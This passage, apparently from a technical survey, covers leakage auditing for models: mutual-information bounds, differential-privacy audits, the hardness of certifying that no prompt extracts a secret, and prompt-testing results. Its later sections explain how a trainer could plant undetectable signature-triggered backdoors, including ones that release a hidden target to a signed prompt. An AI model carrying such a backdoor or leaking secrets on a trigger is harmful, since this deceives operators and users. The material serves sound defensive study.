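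*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on mutual information computed from N samples can't exceed the order of log N if it must hold with high confidence for every distribution. Establishing a 128-bit leak with such a bound would take about 2⁶⁴ samples. Canaries avoid this problem because the tester knows how the secrets were chosen. If an attack recovers 300 out of 300 random 128-bit canaries, its success rate is at least 99% with 95% confidence, and Fano's inequality then implies a leak of at least 125 bits.

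Upper bounds would be more useful for setting budgets, but they are hard to estimate. *Feedback Lunch* (2025), a study of secure communication, tried CLUB, an estimator meant to give an upper bound. Its estimates often exceeded 3 bits, the entropy of the whole message.

A tester can calculate the leak directly when the secret has few possible values and the probability of each reply can be computed for every value. After each reply, the tester updates the probability of each value and measures how much uncertainty remains. If there are 16 equally likely secrets (4 bits) and 3.2 bits of uncertainty remain on average, the replies have leaked an average of 0.8 bits. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses this method on the small model GPT-2. The method's only error comes from averaging over a limited number of sessions.

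### Audits of differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees that one person's record can't make any set of outputs more than e^ε times as likely. An auditor who can't see inside the system can test this by running it many times with the record and many times without it, then comparing the outputs.

Suppose a company claims an ε of 1, which allows a set of outputs to be at most 2.72 times as likely with a record as without it. The auditor picks a set of outputs in advance and finds that they occur in 600 of 1,000 runs with the record and 100 of 1,000 without it. Allowing for chance, the true rate is at least 56.9% with the record and at most 12.0% without it. The ratio is therefore at least 4.7 and ε at least 1.55, so the claim is false.

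If the counts had been 110 and 100, the auditor would have found no violation, but that wouldn't prove the claim, because the definition covers every pair of databases that differ in one record and the auditor tested only one pair. A different record or a different set of outputs might have shown a larger ratio.

*Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (Shi and Ma, 2025) treats the audit as a statistical test that can err by failing a system that meets its privacy guarantee or passing one that violates it. Shi and Ma prove that, without assumptions about the outputs, no auditor can keep both error rates low, however many runs they make. If the auditor wrongly fails compliant systems at most 5% of the time, some system that severely violates the guarantee will pass at least 95% of the time.

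An extreme case helps explain why. Suppose a system returns a 40-digit number, chosen from one enormous secret list if the record is present and from another if it isn't. Anyone who had the lists could tell from a single answer whether the record was present. An auditor without them would see only unrelated numbers, even after a few thousand answers, just as they would from a system that ignored the record.

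Real privacy systems usually add a known kind of noise, which makes an audit much more informative. Shi and Ma assume that, as the output increases, the ratio between its probabilities with and without the record only rises or only falls, as it does with the bell-shaped noise that many systems use. The auditor then needs to check only outputs above or below some threshold. The chance of missing a violation of a given size shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows, though their proof doesn't cover differences that show up only in extremely rare outputs.

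### Finding a leak and proving there is none

Testers who can inspect a model's parameters might try to prove that no permitted prompt makes it leak hidden information, a form of *certification*. Feng and Stiller studied how hard this is in general, assuming that the tester has a complete description of the model, a limit on prompt length and an efficient program that recognises a leak.

The certifier can easily check whether a given prompt leaks by running the model on it and looking at the output. Deciding whether any leaking prompt exists is *NP-complete*, which means it is one of the hardest problems in the class NP. This class contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the leaking prompt.

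Certifying that no leaking prompt exists is *co-NP-complete*. Problems in co-NP have short, checkable proofs for "no" answers, and here a single leaking prompt proves that a model isn't safe. But unless NP and co-NP are the same class, which most researchers doubt, no system of short, quickly checkable proofs can cover every safe model.

Feng and Stiller prove this by building a network around a logical puzzle. The network reads a prompt of zeros and ones as a list of false and true statements, and prints the secret only if they satisfy a formula. Take the formula

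(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

Of the eight prompts from 000 to 111, only 010 and 101 satisfy the formula, so only those two leak. Eight prompts are easy to check, but with 100 statements there are about 10³⁰, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula with three terms in each bracket. A method that could quickly tell whether any given network of this kind leaks could also quickly tell whether any given formula of this kind can be satisfied.

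Certification can be even harder if the model samples its words randomly. The certifier then has to show that no prompt has more than, say, a 1% chance of causing a leak. In general, this involves counting the random choices that cause a leak as well as searching through prompts. The difficulty falls back to co-NP if the only randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities that the certifier can compute.

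### A model that is easy to certify

Feng and Stiller prove, however, that certification is fast for a restricted kind of attention model. In this model, each token first interacts only with a short window of nearby tokens. A single global *attention head* then takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, and that average decides between two possible outputs. The proof requires that the model not sample at random and that its final arithmetic be exact.

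In the simplest version, each token affects the average independently of its neighbours. Suppose the model leaks if the weighted average of the tokens' values exceeds 0.5. If a token has weight b and value v, this happens exactly when the sum of b × (v − 0.5) over all the tokens is positive. The certifier can therefore choose the token with the largest b × (v − 0.5) at each position and check whether the total is positive. With 100 positions and two possible tokens at each, this means comparing 200 numbers instead of testing 2¹⁰⁰ prompts. If tokens interact only within short windows, the certifier can still work through the prompt from left to right, keeping track of the last few tokens.

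The shortcut fails with two global heads. Each head has its own average with its own total weight, so the token that raises one average most may lower the other. Exact certification is then co-NP-complete again, as it is with two global layers of one head each. Large language models have many heads and layers, so the shortcut doesn't provide a way to certify them.

### What 256 random prompts miss

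A tester can avoid these difficulties by limiting the inputs to a list short enough to check completely. Feng and Stiller built prompts from four parts with eight options each, for a total of 4,096 prompts per code. They tested 48 pairs, each consisting of a fine-tuned model and a code, on every prompt. In 30 of the pairs, at least one prompt caused a leak.

Based on these complete results, a tester who tried only 256 of the 4,096 prompts, picked at random for each of the 30 leaking pairs, would be expected to find no leak in 41.06% of those pairs.

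The calculation is simple when only one prompt leaks. The tester picks 256/4,096 of the prompts, or 6.25%, so the chance of missing the leaking one is 93.75%. With ten leaking prompts, the tester has to miss them all, which has a probability of about 0.9375¹⁰, or 52%. In general, if w of N prompts leak and the tester tries B of them, the exact chance is

C(N − w, B) / C(N, B),

where C(N, B) is the number of ways to choose B prompts from N.

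| Leaking prompts out of 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.75% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 46 | 5.05% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

The third row also gives the 95% upper limit on the number of prompts that leak in such a test. If none of the 256 prompts tested leaks, as many as 46 of the 4,096 could still do so.

Most of the expected misses (10.46 of 12.32) came from the 13 of 30 pairs that rarely leaked, on seven prompts or fewer. For the other 17 pairs, a random test would have missed the leak only about 11% of the time.

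Choosing prompts adaptively didn't fix this. One method favoured prompts that shared parts with those that had already leaked. With 256 prompts, it found about 28% of all the leaking prompts, compared with 6.25% for random choice, but it typically missed 43% of the leaking pairs. Until it found the first leak, it had nothing to guide its choices, as with the device that only answers "right" or "wrong" to a guessed PIN. Feng and Stiller also prove that a tester who learns only whether each prompt leaks must, in the worst case, try all 4,096 before declaring the model safe.

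Even a complete check covers only the listed prompts under the conditions of the test. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 31 pairs leaked instead of 30, probably because grouping slightly changes a model's arithmetic. Rerunning them one at a time in the same order reproduced every reply from the first one-at-a-time run. Their adaptive search, which wasn't limited to the list, also extracted the code from the pair that had leaked only in the grouped run.

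### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Feng and Stiller's hardness results concern the worst possible model. Such a model might never occur by accident, but someone could build one on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how a dishonest company could train a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by querying it.

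In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a check based on a *digital signature*, a string that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as it would without the check.

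To find the backdoor by querying, the bank would have to forge a valid signature and submit it in an application. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored and honest models differ. The limits on adaptive data analysis rest on the same unproven assumption.

The 3/n rule still holds for this model but gives little protection. After a billion clean random applications, the bank could correctly conclude that at most about three in a billion such applications trigger the backdoor, but the key holder can trigger it every time. A trainer could use the same kind of check to make a model release a hidden target only in response to a signed prompt, and any canary test limited to queries would probably miss it.

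Reading the model's parameters might expose this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature check there. Even then, the bank couldn't work out an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a second construction that efficient testers can't detect even with all the parameters and training data, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this second construction covers only networks with a single layer of random weights, not ordinary pre-trained models.

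In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. The parameters of honest and backdoored networks follow almost the same distribution, so an inspector couldn't reliably tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. But their backdoor has a different effect, letting the key holder find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical.

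A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which disables a trigger that depends on tiny changes to the input. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. More training may not help either, since the same researchers show how to build a network that standard training methods leave unchanged.

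### Testing in practice, and guarantees that don't depend on the model

These results rule out a general method for certifying models, but testing can still find leaks. There is no reason to expect an accidental leak to be hidden behind a logical puzzle or a signature. In Feng and Stiller's experiment, 256 prompts per code would have exposed more than half of the leaking pairs. Repairing those leaks would remove the ones an attacker is most likely to find by chance. An operator gains most from trying different kinds of attack, including trained decoders, because more prompts of the same kind can't reveal a leak of a different kind.

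The risk from the remaining leaks depends on the attacker. Someone who sends a few random prompts to one deployment will probably miss a leak that occurs on one prompt in 4,096, but an attacker who can practise on a public version of the model can search for that prompt in advance and use it wherever the model is deployed. If the model's trainer may have planted a backdoor, a test that finds no leaks is almost no evidence of safety.

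An operator who needs a guarantee can put the restriction outside the model. Feng and Stiller describe a filter that checks every reply and replaces any that contains the secret with a fixed safe one, so users never see a reply that the filter recognises as a leak. But the filter doesn't stop the statistical traces that Fairoze and colleagues found, and a replaced reply can leak information just as a refusal can. If a user asks the model to repeat a guessed secret, the replacement may confirm the guess. This is a risk for a four-digit PIN, but not for a long random code, which is too hard to guess.

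Restricting the output to a few possible values gives a broader guarantee. Suppose a separate program passes on only "approve" or "reject" and shuts down after 100 answers in total across all users. By the counting bound, anyone's chance of naming a random 128-bit key held by the model is then at most 1 in 268 million, as in the earlier example. This holds even if the model contains a backdoor designed to leak the key, as long as response times, error messages and other routes reveal nothing more.
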